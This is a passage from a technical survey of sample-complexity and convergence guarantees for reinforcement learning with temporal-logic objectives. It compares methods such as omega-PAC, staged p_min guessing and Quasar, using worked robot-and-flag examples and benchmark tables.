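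The benchmarks in the 2014 paper cover only the version that is given the full model. In the 2024 revision, Brázdil and colleagues describe the sampling algorithm mainly as a proof that such a guarantee is possible. They also correct the original argument, which applied a bound for independent events to dependent ones and wrongly claimed that the algorithm eventually follows a near-optimal policy. They find similar errors in the earlier work on delayed Q-learning that inspired the algorithm, and replace the faulty steps with a new proof.

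Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, produced the first practical algorithm. They report that earlier PAC methods would run for longer than the age of the universe on systems with a handful of states, whereas theirs often gives reasonably precise results within minutes. It needs only p_min, but can also use the graph if the user knows it. According to Brázdil and colleagues, storing a model of the observed transitions made it faster, although a further "fast" variant has no proof of convergence. With a stored model, the algorithm can test for end components by counting visits to each state-action pair. For the same three states, two actions and p_min as before, 63 visits to each pair keep the chance of a missed transition below the error allowed for that first simulation.

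### An interval that can stay vacuous

Ashok and colleagues adapt bounded value iteration to estimated probabilities. If a transition occurs in k out of n samples, the learner uses the cautious estimate max(0, k/n − c), where

c = √(ln(2/δ_P)/(2n))

and δ_P is the permitted chance of error for that transition. The cautious estimates add up to less than 1. For the lower bound, the learner assumes that the missing probability leads to certain failure, and for the upper bound that it leads to certain success.

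The algorithm is *anytime*: the user can stop it at any point and get an interval that contains the best achievable value, with the stated confidence. The interval may not say much, however. Take the dock with a single action and p = 0.01, so that the flag has probability 0.009 and the water 0.001 at each step. With δ_P = 0.01, and observed frequencies equal to the true probabilities, the interval for F flag narrows as follows:

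| Samples at the dock | Error allowance c | Interval for the value |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0163 | 0 to 1 |
| 100,000 | 0.0051 | 0.25 to 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0016 | 0.63 to 1 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0005 | 0.81 to 0.95 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.0002 | 0.87 to 0.92 |

After 10,000 samples, the robot has left the dock about 100 times, but the interval still contains every possible probability. The upper bound falls below 1 only when c is below the probability of entering the water, 0.001. The method wastes samples here because it allows the same absolute error for rare and common transitions. About 1,000 of the first 100,000 samples are exits, and their destinations alone would be enough to estimate the share that reach the flag to within about 0.05.

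The table also assumes the learner knows that the water is permanent, which it needs p_min to infer. Without p_min, the missing probability might always include a rare way from the water to the flag, so the water's upper bound would stay at 1. With p_min = 0.001, the learner can rule out any particular way out with 99% confidence after trying each action in the water 4,603 times. The learner can compute the lower bound without p_min, because ignoring unseen routes to the flag can only make that bound too low.

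For G ¬water, the reverse is true. A policy's probability of staying dry is 1 minus its probability of reaching the water, so an upper limit on the probability of staying dry does not require p_min, but a lower limit, such as a safety guarantee, does.

### Planning for the worst model that fits the data

Imprecise knowledge can also be modelled with a robust MDP, which gives each state–action pair a set of possible distributions over next states instead of a single one. An adversary picks from this set after seeing the agent's action, and the agent maximises the satisfaction probability it can guarantee against every choice. If the sets are confidence regions around estimates from data, the guarantee holds for the true environment with the same confidence.

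Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Analysis of ω-Regular Robust MDPs*, show how to compute this guaranteed probability exactly for every omega-regular objective when linear inequalities describe the sets. They prove that both the agent and the adversary have optimal policies that are deterministic and memoryless on the product. Their algorithm alternates between evaluating the agent's policy against the worst case and improving it, until no improvement is possible. Each evaluation takes polynomial time. On two benchmarks where the number of possible successors grows with problem size, the algorithm scaled much better than an explicit translation into a two-player game. The translation was faster on a third benchmark, where each action has few successors.

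However, a robust MDP still requires knowledge of the graph. Suppose the robot has waited at its dock a million times and never slipped. A standard confidence region allows every distribution within some distance r of the estimate, including some with a small chance of slipping. For any positive r, the adversary can make the robot slip with some fixed probability at every step, so the guaranteed probability of G ¬water is 0. More data reduce r but never to zero. If the designer knows that slipping is impossible while waiting, a linear constraint can set the probability of slipping to 0, and the guaranteed probability of G ¬water becomes 1. Linear constraints can also require a known transition to have probability at least p_min.

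### Where could a trustworthy p_min come from?

The designer cannot infer p_min from the smallest frequency in a sample, because transitions that have not occurred yet may be rarer. Setting p_min too high undermines the guarantee. Suppose a designer uses p_min = 0.001, but a robot waiting at the dock slips into the water with probability one in a million at each step. After the 5,191 samples calculated earlier, the learner has a 99.5% chance of having seen no slip. If it has seen none, it treats the dock as a place where the robot can wait safely forever, although the true probability of staying dry there forever is 0. Setting p_min too low is safe, but the number of samples required grows at least in proportion to 1/p_min.

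A designer can sometimes determine p_min from the system itself. Communication protocols that choose random delays specify the probabilities of their choices, and a simulator's source code may show the rarest event it can generate. But the full model may then be available too, and a guarantee learned in a simulator holds only for the simulator. The product MDP has the same p_min as the environment, because the formula's deterministic automaton adds no randomness.

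For a physical robot, p_min depends partly on how the designer divides the world into states. If the robot lands on a neighbouring tile 1% of the time, dividing that tile into 100 smaller ones may lower p_min from 0.01 to about 0.0001 without changing how the robot behaves. Palasamudram and colleagues regard p_min as typically unknown in reinforcement learning.

A lower bound of this kind is also an odd assumption about physical failures. With p_min = 0.001, the designer asserts that the brakes either never fail or fail at least once in a thousand uses on average. Engineers usually have evidence for an upper bound instead, such as a failure probability of at most one in a billion per step. An upper bound doesn't provide a p_min, but it can justify leaving the failure out of the model for a limited time. Over a million steps, this omission changes the probability of any event by at most 0.001.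 Over an unlimited run, however, a failure with a fixed positive probability at every step is certain to happen.

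## Can a bound on how long the task takes replace knowledge of the probabilities?

A designer who doesn't know the smallest nonzero transition probability, p_min, may still know roughly how long the task should take. Kearns and Singh's guarantee for average reward depends on such a time, the mixing time, but defining the mixing time requires a reward function. Perez and colleagues define a counterpart for omega-regular objectives, the *recurrence time*, and prove that a learner with an upper bound on it doesn't need to know the graph or p_min.

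### When a finite run shows its infinite behaviour

Under a deterministic memoryless policy on the product MDP, a run will, with probability 1, enter a set of states that it cannot leave and visit each of them infinitely often. This final set determines whether the run satisfies the formula. The policy's ε-recurrence time is the smallest T such that, with probability at least 1 − ε, a run of T steps visits every state of a final set twice. The MDP's ε-recurrence time is the largest ε-recurrence time of any such policy.

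In M₁, the policy that always chooses *left* has the flag as its final set, and the robot is still at the dock after n steps with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For ε = 0.05, T is about 3/p, which is 30 steps for p = 0.1 and 3,000 for p = 0.001. A learner that knows T therefore also knows p roughly.

The second visit is meant to show that the run can come back, but this works only if the visits form two complete rounds. Suppose a robot spends ten steps at its dock, moves to the flag and spends ten steps there. It has visited both places at least twice but has never returned from the flag. The return may be impossible, or it may have a probability of one in a billion per step, and whether G F dock holds depends on which. The proof by Perez and colleagues only counts visits to each state, so it does not account for this case. The proof works if the run has to visit every state in the set and then visit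 them all again.

### The omega-PAC algorithm

Perez and colleagues' algorithm, omega-PAC, learns from runs and resets. It adapts R-MAX, an earlier algorithm by Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz for reward objectives. The learner treats a state–action pair as known once it has sampled the pair k times, and repeats four steps:

1. Build a model of the product MDP. Known pairs get their observed transition frequencies, and every unknown pair leads to an imaginary state in which the run is certain to succeed.
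2. Compute the policy with the highest satisfaction probability in this model.
3. Follow that policy for T steps from the initial state, record the transitions and reset.
4. Stop if every action is known in every state that the policy can reach within T steps in the model, and return the policy.

The imaginary state makes the learner explore. Apart from estimation errors, the model never underestimates what the agent can achieve. If the current policy is worse than the best one by α, the model must be overestimating it because some runs enter unknown pairs. Perez and colleagues show that a run enters an unknown pair within T steps with probability at least α − ε. The learner can visit unknown pairs at most k·|S|·|A| times in total, so it cannot keep choosing bad policies for long.

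The threshold is

k = |S|²·T²·ln(2|S||A|/δ)/(2ε²),

which brings each estimated probability within ε/(|S|·T) of the true one. One step then adds an error of at most ε/T, and T steps add at most ε. Another 2ε allows for runs in the learned model that have not gone round their final set by step T. A policy's value in the model is therefore within 3ε of its true value. The learned policy may be overrated by this much and the best policy underrated by as much, so the returned policy is 6ε-optimal with probability at least 1 − δ.

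The sample bound is, up to logarithmic factors,

|S|³·|A|·T³/ε⁴.

The bound comes from the k·|S|·|A| visits, the T steps in each run, and a factor of 1/ε² for the runs that miss the unknown state-action pairs. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, it limits the number of steps at which the learner's current policy is not 9ε-optimal. Like the definition that Alur and colleagues use, it counts mistakes and does not limit how long the algorithm runs. Perez and colleagues prove only that the algorithm stops with probability 1, and a state that the policy rarely reaches can delay termination.

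### Seventy-one million samples per action

Perez and colleagues tested omega-PAC on a small grid with one trap cell. The agent has four diagonal actions. *North-east*, for example, moves it north or east with probability 0.4 each, and otherwise leaves it in place. The task is to visit two particular cells infinitely often. The product has 12 states, and T is 19 for ε = 1/20.

With δ = 1/10, the formula for k gives about 71 million samples per state–action pair, or 3.4 billion if all 48 pairs have to reach the threshold. Even then, the guarantee allows a loss of up to 6ε = 0.3. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.05 requires ε = 1/120, which multiplies k by at least 36.

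The run took about 40 minutes on a laptop processor. Perez and colleagues never saw the algorithm return a suboptimal policy, and they suggest that the k in their theorem may be needlessly large. A second experiment, on a chain of eight states, supports this. The agent can either continue along the chain or try to jump to an accepting state, and the jump's chance of success halves from each state to the next. With T = 8, ε = 1/60 and δ = 1/10, the theorem requires k to be about 43 million. Perez and colleagues ran the algorithm 20 times for each of several values of k and found that a small k was typically enough.

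M₁ and M₂ show how loose the threshold can be. For p = 0.001, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, omega-PAC needs about 77 billion samples of each pair, while a learner that bases its choice on the first exit needs 1,609 samples in total. Omega-PAC needs so many more because it estimates the exit probability to within a tiny fraction of p, even though a single exit reveals the right action.

A designer who knows p_min can calculate an upper bound on T. Perez and colleagues prove that

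T ≤ 2|S|·ln(ε/2)/ln(1 − p_min^|S|).

In the grid, p_min is 0.2, and this bound is about 2 × 10¹⁰ steps instead of 19. Because k grows with the square of T, the threshold would rise to about 9 × 10²⁵ samples per pair. Omega-PAC is usable only if the designer has a much better estimate of T than p_min alone provides.

### Counting only the runs that succeed

The recurrence time also depends on policies nobody would want to use. Suppose the robot can reach its flag in 100 steps on average, but can also circle in a yard until its brakes fail, with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure at each step. The circling policy enters its final set only when the brakes fail, so T is at least three billion.

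For reachability objectives, Svoboda, Bansal and Chatterjee (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Reachability Specifications*, use a time that ignores such policies. The *expected conditional distance* of a policy is the average number of steps to the target among the runs that reach it. For an environment, it is the smallest such average among the optimal policies. If the robot leaves its dock with probability 0.01 per step, and nine exits in ten lead to the flag, the distance is 100 steps. The expected time over all runs would be infinite, because one run in ten never reaches the flag. (The paper's formal definition counts those runs as zero and averages over all runs, which gives 90. The argument below works for both versions.)

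A bound ℓ on this distance makes it possible to cut runs short. Suppose a fraction x of the successful runs takes more than m steps. These runs alone contribute more than x·m to the average, so x is less than ℓ/m (Markov's inequality). With m = ℓ/ε, at most a fraction ε of the successful runs takes more than m steps, so a deadline of ℓ/ε steps lowers the success probability by at most ε.

The learner can therefore replace F flag with F≤H flag, where H = 2ℓ/ε, which is a finitary formula with a PAC guarantee. An ε/2-optimal policy for the bounded formula loses at most ε/2 from learning and ε/2 from the deadline. For the dock with ℓ = 100, Markov's inequality gives a deadline of 1,000 steps if the deadline may lose at most 0.1, although 219 steps would be enough. But if nine successful runs in ten took one step and the tenth took 1,000, the average would still be about 100, and any deadline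 below 1,000 would lose a tenth of the successes.

Svoboda and colleagues first learn a model of the states that some policy can reach with reasonable probability within 6ℓ/ε steps, then plan in that model. The expected number of samples is, up to logarithmic factors, at most

|S|⁶·|A|·ℓ³/ε⁶.

This bound has three more factors of |S| and two more of 1/ε than omega-PAC's. With 12 states and ε = 0.05, it is smaller only if ℓ is less than about T/90, ignoring constants. In the yard example, where ℓ is 100 and T is three billion, it is far smaller. The high power of |S| comes from this particular algorithm. If the learner gives F≤H flag to ORLC, the fixed-horizon algorithm that Yang and colleagues used, their bound becomes |S|²·|A|·ℓ⁴/ε⁵.

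Some dependence on ℓ is unavoidable for a learner that has to follow runs. Svoboda and colleagues describe a corridor that takes ℓ − 1 steps on average and ends at a fork, where one action leads to the target and the other to a dead end. The learner can only guess which action is right until it reaches the fork. With ℓ = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, it has at least a 10% chance of outputting 399 or more wrong policies. This holds even if the learner knows which states can follow which, as long as it doesn't know which action leads where. A generative model would make this example easy, because the learner could sample the fork directly.

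### When an opponent can cause delays

*PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Kebis, 2026) covers games in which one player tries to reach the target and the other tries to prevent it. Both players learn from the same simulator, but each has its own algorithm and sees only the states where that player moves.

The deadline is harder to choose here, because an opponent may try to delay losing until after it. In a version of their example, the robot can cross to the flag, which works 90% of the time, or let its opponent choose the route. The opponent can pick a crossing that works 80% of the time or a raft that lands at the flag with probability 0.001 per step. Without a deadline, the raft always lands eventually, so the opponent should pick the crossing. With a deadline of 100 steps, the raft lands in time less than 10% of the time,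 so the opponent should pick the raft. An opponent strategy learned with this deadline would therefore be wrong for the game without one.

Five natural ways of extending the expected conditional distance to games give only one or two steps in this example, because each lets one of the players choose a quick ending. Asadi and colleagues instead consider every strategy the opponent might use. For each, they find how long the quickest of the robot's best responses takes, and they define the distance as the largest of these times. Here it is 1,001 steps, one to hand over the choice and 1,000 on the raft.

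If L is an upper bound on this distance, a horizon of 2(L + 1)/ε is long enough, by the same use of Markov's inequality. The extra 1 covers cases where no best response is exactly the quickest. For L = 1,001 and ε = 0.1, the horizon is 20,040 steps. The sample bound is |S|³·|A|·L⁷/ε¹⁰, up to logarithmic factors. This bound is polynomial, but at ε = 0.1 the factor 1/ε¹⁰ alone is ten billion.

### Objectives that require coming back

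Expected conditional distance is not enough for G F flag, because the robot has to keep returning after its first arrival. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (Wagner, Witzman and Ong, 2025) studies how much a learner has to know for such tasks, including when there is a constraint. For example, a robot may have to maximise its probability of servicing some sites infinitely often while keeping its probability of returning to a charger infinitely often above a threshold q.

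Under the constraint, there may be no optimal memoryless policy. Suppose the best compromise is to leave the dock in exactly 20% of runs. A memoryless policy cannot do this, because it either never leaves or is certain to leave eventually. The agent can instead toss a biased coin before each run to choose between two policies, and follow the chosen one throughout. Wagner and colleagues prove that whenever some policy meets the constraint, there is an optimal mixture of two memoryless policies, which may choose actions at random.

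Their learner has a generative model and needs two bounds. One is an upper bound B on the *transient time*, the longest expected time before a run enters its final set, over all starting states and deterministic memoryless policies. The other is a lower bound p on the probability of any possible transition inside a maximal end component, meaning one that is not part of a larger end component. The number of samples per state–action pair is then, up to logarithmic factors,

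1/p + B/ε².

The algorithm uses the observed transitions to find the maximal end components, merges each into a single state with an extra *stay* action, and solves the remaining reachability problem. Finding the end components requires observing every transition inside them, which takes about 1/p samples, and an exit from each state-action pair that can leave, which takes about B samples. An exit can't be much rarer than 1/B, because some policy could then wait more than B steps for it on average. With three states, two actions, p = 0.001 and B = 1,000, the algorithm finds all the end components with 90% probability after 5,481 samples of each pair.

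For reachability, B/ε² samples per pair are enough, but for recurrence the 1/p term is unavoidable. Consider a robot with the objective G F flag that can take a ferry or go to an island. The ferry takes it to a permanent flag half the time and into the water otherwise. On the island, the robot visits a second flag with probability β at each step and then returns to where it was. If β is zero, the island is worthless and the ferry is the best choice, but if β is positive, however small, the robot visits the island's flag infinitely often with probability 1. The robot enters its final set within two steps in both cases, so knowing B does not help distinguish them. Wagner and colleagues use this kind of environment to prove a lower bound that matches their upper bound up to logarithmic factors.

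The recurrence time combines both kinds of delay, since a run has to find its final set and then go round it twice. But omega-PAC's threshold grows with T², whereas the sample count from Wagner and colleagues grows only linearly with B and 1/p. In M₁ and M₂ with p = 0.001 and ε = 0.05, B/ε² is 400,000 samples per pair before constants and logarithms, compared with 77 billion for omega-PAC.

### Is a duration easier to know than a probability?

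Of these quantities, a designer is most likely to know the expected conditional distance. It is measured in steps towards the goal, and unlike p_min, it need not change when the designer divides the tiles into smaller ones. Rare failures hardly affect it if the robot normally finishes long before they occur. The recurrence time, by contrast, rises with smaller tiles because the run has to visit each of them twice, and an irrelevant failure can raise it to billions of steps, as in the yard example.

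The designer cannot infer any of these bounds, or p_min, from samples alone. Knowing p_min gives a bound on the expected conditional distance, but that bound can be as large as (1/p_min)^|S|. Asadi and colleagues leave better estimates to future work.

Svoboda and colleagues call the distance an external parameter, which the user can set without knowing anything about the environment. But in a 2026 paper that all three of them co-wrote, Palasamudram and colleagues list it among the typically unknown internal parameters of an environment. The two descriptions refer to different guarantees. For any ℓ, the 2024 algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best one *whose distance is at most ℓ*. This policy is guaranteed to be within ε of the best one overall only if ℓ is at least the environment's true distance, which the user can't check without knowing the environment.

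The robot can try to cross to the flag, which succeeds with probability 0.9, or board a raft that always gets there but takes 1,000 steps on average. With ℓ = 10, hardly any boarding is allowed, and the best success probability is about 0.90. A learner may then always cross and fail one time in ten. This satisfies the learner's guarantee, but that guarantee is weaker than ε-optimality for F flag. In M₁ with p = 10⁻⁶ and ℓ = 100, the best policy within the limit succeeds only about 1.4% of the time, so at ε = 0.1 the learner may choose either action. Used this way, ℓ is a soft deadline and has the same drawbacks as a deadline in the formula.

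An underestimate of the recurrence time is more dangerous, because the guarantee then fails without warning. Suppose a robot has to stay at its dock forever and has two ways of waiting. One is safe, and the other lets it slip into the water with probability p per step. The designer runs omega-PAC with T = 20, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, which makes k about 1.4 million.

| Slip probability p | True recurrence time | Chance of seeing no slip in k samples |
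|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 300 | practically 0 |
| 0.0001 | about 30,000 | practically 0 |
| 0.000001 | about 3 million | 25% |
| 0.00000001 | about 300 million | 98.6% |

The large threshold gives some protection here. Even when the true recurrence time is 30,000 steps, the learner sees about 140 slips and plans to avoid them. At the smallest p, the learner will almost certainly see none and may then return the policy that is certain to end in the water. The protection also fails if the robot has to walk more than 20 steps to reach an important state, because the learner resets before it gets there.

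Overestimating T or ℓ is safe but requires more samples. Doubling either one multiplies its published sample bound by eight. A designer who bases a tighter estimate on records of past missions may set it too low, because the records show only how long the existing policies took. If every robot so far has crossed, the records contain only quick arrivals, and an ℓ based on them rules out the slower raft that never fails.

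## What does convergence in the limit promise?

A designer who can't guarantee any bound on the environment can have the learner guess one. If the learner keeps halving its guess for the smallest nonzero transition probability, p_min, the guess will fall below the true value after finitely many rounds. Nobody can tell when this has happened, but that doesn't matter if the learner never stops. Several algorithms use this idea to obtain guarantees that hold in every environment, though these are not PAC guarantees.

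### Four promises about a sequence of policies

Suppose a learner trains forever and outputs a new policy from time to time. Its designer might promise any of the following:

| Promise | What it means | Possible in every environment for |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence of values | With probability 1, the policies' satisfaction probabilities approach the best achievable one | every LTL formula |
| Eventual optimality | With probability 1, there is a finite time after which every policy is optimal | every LTL formula |
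| A deadline | After N samples, with N fixed in advance, the policy is ε-optimal with probability at least 1 − δ | finitary formulas only |
| A stopping rule | The learner decides when to stop, and its last policy is ε-optimal with probability at least 1 − δ | finitary formulas only |

The PAC guarantee sets a deadline. A stopping rule instead lets the learner train for longer where important events are rare, but it still can't guarantee a good policy with high probability. In M₁ and M₂, where one action leads from the dock to the flag and the other into the water, the learner could wait for the first exit. But it must also stop in a third environment, where the robot can never leave the dock. There, it stops by some step N in at least 95% of training runs. If the exit probability p in M₁ and M₂ is small enough, N samples contain no exit at least 95% of the time. In each of these two environments,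 the learner then stops before seeing an exit at least 90% of the time. No policy suits both, so in one of them it fails at least 45% of the time.

A learner can eventually become optimal in all three environments. One that follows the first exit it sees makes finitely many mistakes in M₁ and M₂, and every policy is optimal for F flag in the third.

The values of a learner's policies can converge to the optimal value without the policies ever becoming optimal. In M₁, a policy that randomizes once at the start and goes the wrong way forever with probability 1/n has value 1 − 1/n, which approaches 1 as n grows but never reaches it. If the learner outputs only deterministic memoryless policies on the product MDP, however, convergence in value and eventual optimality are equivalent. There are finitely many such policies, so their values cannot approach the best value without reaching it.

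### Raising the discount factor round by round

Alur and colleagues left open whether any learner converges for every LTL formula. Le, Wagner and colleagues answered this question in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (2024), using their exact translation to average reward.

Their reward machine follows the formula's automaton and also records which transitions of the product MDP the run has taken. These transitions determine which accepting end components appear to exist, and the machine prescribes one action in each state of such a component. The robot earns 1 per step while it is in the component and keeps to the prescribed actions. If it deviates, it earns nothing until it discovers a new transition. Without the prescription, a robot with the objective G F flag could stay in an accepting end component by waiting at the dock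 forever, and would earn full reward without satisfying the objective.

A run earns an average reward of 1 only if it follows the prescribed actions forever. With probability 1, such a run takes every transition that these actions can cause, so the end component is real and the run satisfies the formula. A policy's average reward therefore never exceeds its probability of satisfying the formula. The optimal average reward equals the optimal satisfaction probability, because a policy can switch to the prescribed actions once it reaches a true accepting component. So any policy that is ε-optimal for the average reward is also ε-optimal for the formula. The machine can require a lot of memory, because it needs a state for each set of transitions that might have occurred, and 20 possible transitions have over a million subsets. If the graph is known, a machine with one more state than the automaton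 is enough.

The learner then works in rounds. In round k, it runs a PAC algorithm for discounted reward with discount factor 1 − 1/k, tolerance 1/k and failure probability 1/k². Two facts give eventual optimality:

- The failure probabilities add up to about 1.64. The expected number of failed rounds is therefore finite, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail.
- A policy with long-run average a has a discounted total of roughly a/(1 − γ), which is ak in round k. If its average is below the best by g, it falls behind by about gk, and eventually this exceeds the tolerance of 1/k. Since there are finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, one round is late enough to exclude all the suboptimal ones.

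The second fact holds only for deterministic policies, although the paper's lemma assumes only that policies are memoryless. A randomised policy could reduce its shortfall g each round and stay within the tolerance every time.

The slow raft example shows how late a learner can begin to output the optimal policy. Crossing reaches the flag with probability 0.9. The raft always gets there eventually, but lands with probability 0.001 per step. If the robot earns 1 per step once it has reached the flag, the raft has the higher discounted total only from round 9,002 on. In nearly all of the earlier rounds, the learner outputs crossing, which fails one time in ten. If the raft is ten times slower, it takes about 90,000 rounds for the raft to have the higher total.

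The learner could instead guess ever larger mixing times, which older average-reward guarantees depend on. Le and colleagues explain that this works for a fixed tolerance ε, but that it is unclear how to extend it to exact optimality. The learner would have to reduce ε as it goes, and the mixing time depends on ε. Guessing p_min avoids this problem because p_min does not depend on ε.

### Guessing p_min in stages

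Palasamudram and colleagues build their algorithm for reachability on this guess. In stage k, the learner does the following:

1. It sets its guess p_k for p_min, its tolerance ε_k and its failure probability δ_k all to 2⁻ᵏ.
2. It simulates N_k runs from the initial state, choosing sometimes the actions that looked best in the previous stage and sometimes random ones. It adds the new transitions to its counts from earlier stages.
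3. It merges each apparent end component into one state, once it has sampled every action there often enough to rule out, with high confidence, an exit of probability p_k or more.
4. It computes lower and upper bounds on the values by bounded value iteration, starting afresh so that mistakes from earlier stages do not persist.
5. It outputs a deterministic memoryless policy that picks actions with the highest upper bounds.

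For the raft, p_min is 0.001, so the guess first falls below it at stage 10, when it is 1/1,024. From then on, with enough runs per stage, each policy is ε_k-optimal with probability at least 1 − δ_k. The best policy always succeeds and the second-best succeeds 90% of the time, so once the tolerance ε_k drops below 0.1, at stage 4, only optimal policies are ε_k-optimal. The failure probabilities δ_k from stage 10 on add up to 1/512, so with probability at least 99.8%, every policy from stage 10 on is optimal.

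The same reasoning works in every environment, because p_min and the gap are always positive and the failure probabilities have a finite sum. The Borel–Cantelli lemma then implies that, with probability 1, only finitely many stages fail. But the learner cannot identify the decisive stage, because it is given neither p_min nor the gap.

Palasamudram and colleagues derive a lower bound on the gap for environments with rational probabilities. If D is the largest common denominator that any state–action pair needs, the gap is at least

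(2D)^(−2|S||A|) · 2^(−2|S|).

For the raft, with four states, two actions and D = 1,000, this value is about 6 × 10⁻⁵⁶, and the tolerance falls below it only at stage 184. A designer who knew D would also know that p_min is at least 1/D, and could name in advance a stage sufficient for optimality. Doing so would require outside information and an enormous safety margin.

Le and colleagues prove that values converge and that every policy is optimal after some finite round. The paper credits them with only the first result and describes its own guarantee as stronger. The staged algorithm adds an implementation and a description of that round in terms of the environment's own quantities.

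The implementation, however, departs from the theory in two ways that the theorem does not cover. It replaces the theoretical N_k, which the paper calls "astronomically large", with one that grows with k² and the number of states discovered. It also stops when the bounds no longer narrow by more than a chosen threshold. The theoretical N_k is so large mostly because of the method of proof, which allows the estimation error to grow by a factor of 1/p_k at every step of a run. For the raft at stage 10, which requires a horizon of about 8,300 steps, the resulting number of samples per transition has about 50,000 digits. By comparison, the earlier estimate based on p_min, which assumes a generative model, gives roughly 10¹¹ samples before constants.

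### Q-learning without a discount

Both algorithms either learn a model or rely on an inner algorithm that typically does. Chang and Bansal avoid this with Quasar, their undiscounted Q-learning algorithm for reachability. Quasar fixes its estimates at 1 in target states and at 0 in other terminal states, and starts them at 0 everywhere else. After each observed step, it moves its estimate for the state and action towards the best estimate for the next state.

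Ordinary Q-learning converges because discounting shrinks errors at every update. Quasar's proof instead uses the expected time to the end of a run. Let T_s be the longest expected time from state s to a terminal state, over all policies, and suppose the error at every state s is at most x·T_s. An exact update averages the errors at the possible next states, where the average of T is at most T_s − 1. The new error is thus at most x·(T_s − 1), so each update multiplies x by at most 1 − 1/T_max, where T_max is the largest T_s. For the raft, T_max is 1,001 steps, so this factor is about 0.999, as with a discount factor of 0.999. But discounting would change which policy is best, while T_max is used only in the proof and the learner does not need its value.

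Real updates use one sampled next state instead of the average. The resulting noise averages out over time if the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, such as 1/n at the nth visit. Once every error is less than half the smallest difference in value between a best action and a worse one, the policy that follows the highest estimates is exactly optimal. Quasar therefore achieves eventual optimality, but the learner again cannot tell when this has happened.

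The proof assumes that no end component contains a non-terminal state. Otherwise the agent could postpone termination forever and T_max would be infinite. Even perfect estimates would not be enough then. If the robot can wait at the dock before crossing, *wait* and *cross* both have value 0.9, because crossing later works just as well. A policy that always chooses to wait when the values are tied never reaches the flag.

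Quasar stores numbers for each state–action pair, on the order of |S|·|A| in total, while a full table of transition estimates has |S|²·|A| entries. The saving is that large only in the worst case. The largest benchmark, Rabin 3, has 45,636 state–action pairs and 137,802 possible transitions. A full table for it would take thousands of times as much space as Quasar, but a learner that stores only the transitions it has observed would need perhaps three times as much.

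### What the benchmarks test

Both groups used the same nine models from a standard verification benchmark set, and the table gives results for six of them. The staged column gives the number of samples until the success rate of the learned policy settled. The Quasar column gives the number of samples until the estimated value at the initial state stayed within 0.01 of the true value. Its results are for a version that waits until a run ends and then updates in reverse order.

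| Benchmark | States | Best value | Staged method | Quasar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IJ 3 | 7 | 1 | 55 | 5 |
| Rabin 3 | 27,766 | 1 | 453,868 | 7 |
| Firewire | 623 | 1 | 3,377,329 | 215 |
| Zeroconf | 670 | 0.00002 | 11,732 | 1 |
| Pacman | 498 | 0.551 | 9,950,147 | about 10,000 |
| CSMA | 1,038 | 0.5 | 569,282,328 | about 10 million |

The staged method's policies settled at stage 2 on the median benchmark and at stage 7 on Pacman, the slowest. Its value bounds took much longer to tighten. On a model of dining philosophers, the policy settled at stage 2, but the bounds began to close only around stage 16. When Chang and Bansal reran the method for 36 hours and took the midpoint of its bounds as its estimate, the error stayed below 0.01 on only two benchmarks, after 28 million samples on IJ 3 and 930 million on Rabin 3. This comparison measures how fast each method estimates the value, not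 how fast it finds a good policy.

Most of the benchmarks barely test whether an algorithm can find a good policy. For the six whose best value is 1, Chang and Bansal explain Quasar's speed with a theorem about environments where every reachable terminal state is a target. If such an environment has no end components, every run ends at a target, so every policy is optimal and a single backward pass copies the correct value, 1, along the whole run. On Zeroconf, the initial estimate of 0 is already accurate enough. In the other two benchmarks, Pacman and CSMA, at most 54 and 16 states respectively offer a choice of action. Quasar's advantage on these two is still large, at factors of roughly 1,000 and 60, although the two columns measure different things.

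The version of Quasar that updates during the run has the same guarantee of convergence as one that needs 215 samples. But on Firewire, where the goal is at least 76 steps away, its estimate at the initial state was still 0 after 280 million samples, even though every run had reached the goal. With step sizes of 1/n, a correct value moves back by about one state per run and then has to outweigh the zeros already averaged in.

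Quasar also lacks a reliable way to stop. Its published pseudocode ends training when no estimate changes by more than a threshold during a run. If the first run ends in the water, all the estimates stay at 0 and training ends immediately. In the experiments, the researchers instead stopped training when the estimates were close to the true values, which they had computed beforehand from the known model.

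### Merging end components without the graph

Any environment in which the robot can wait safely at a non-terminal state violates Quasar's assumption. Chang and Bansal note that merging end components reduces every environment to one that satisfies the assumption, and they did this for Pacman, CSMA and Zeroconf before training. But merging requires the environment's graph, which a learner in an unknown environment does not have. They leave the general case to future work.

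No finite sample can rule out a rare exit from a set of states, but a learner can find the right graph in the limit. An environment has finitely many transitions, each with positive probability, so a learner that tries every reachable state–action pair infinitely often will, with probability 1, see every reachable transition within some finite time. It could therefore merge the end components of the graph observed so far and redo the merging whenever a new transition appears. This would happen only finitely many times, after which the merged environment would be correct. The set of states from which a more complicated formula is certain to succeed also depends only on the graph, so a learner could update it in the same way.

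This would require Quasar to store the observed transitions and end runs that get stuck, which would lose part of the memory saving. The staged method already stores these transitions. Its guess p_k only determines how soon the method treats a set as closed, and the method can correct a wrong merger in a later stage.

### Approximating a formula by finitary ones

Yang's more general approach also covers objectives that LTL cannot express. It considers a finite set of deterministic policies, such as all those with a given amount of memory. An objective is *limit PAC-learnable* if there is a sequence of PAC-learnable objectives such that, under each of these policies, the probability that the nth objective differs noticeably from the true one tends to zero. From some finite but unknown n onward, good policies for the nth objective are then also good for the true one. A reward scheme with fixed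 parameters lacks this property and may settle on the wrong policy.

F flag is the limit of F≤n flag as n grows. In M₁ with p = 0.001, their values under the right policy differ by less than 0.01 once n reaches 4,603. Yang proves that every objective that is a single limit of computable objectives is limit PAC-learnable. Such objectives include every formula in the obligation class, average reward, and "reach the goal and then retrace your steps".

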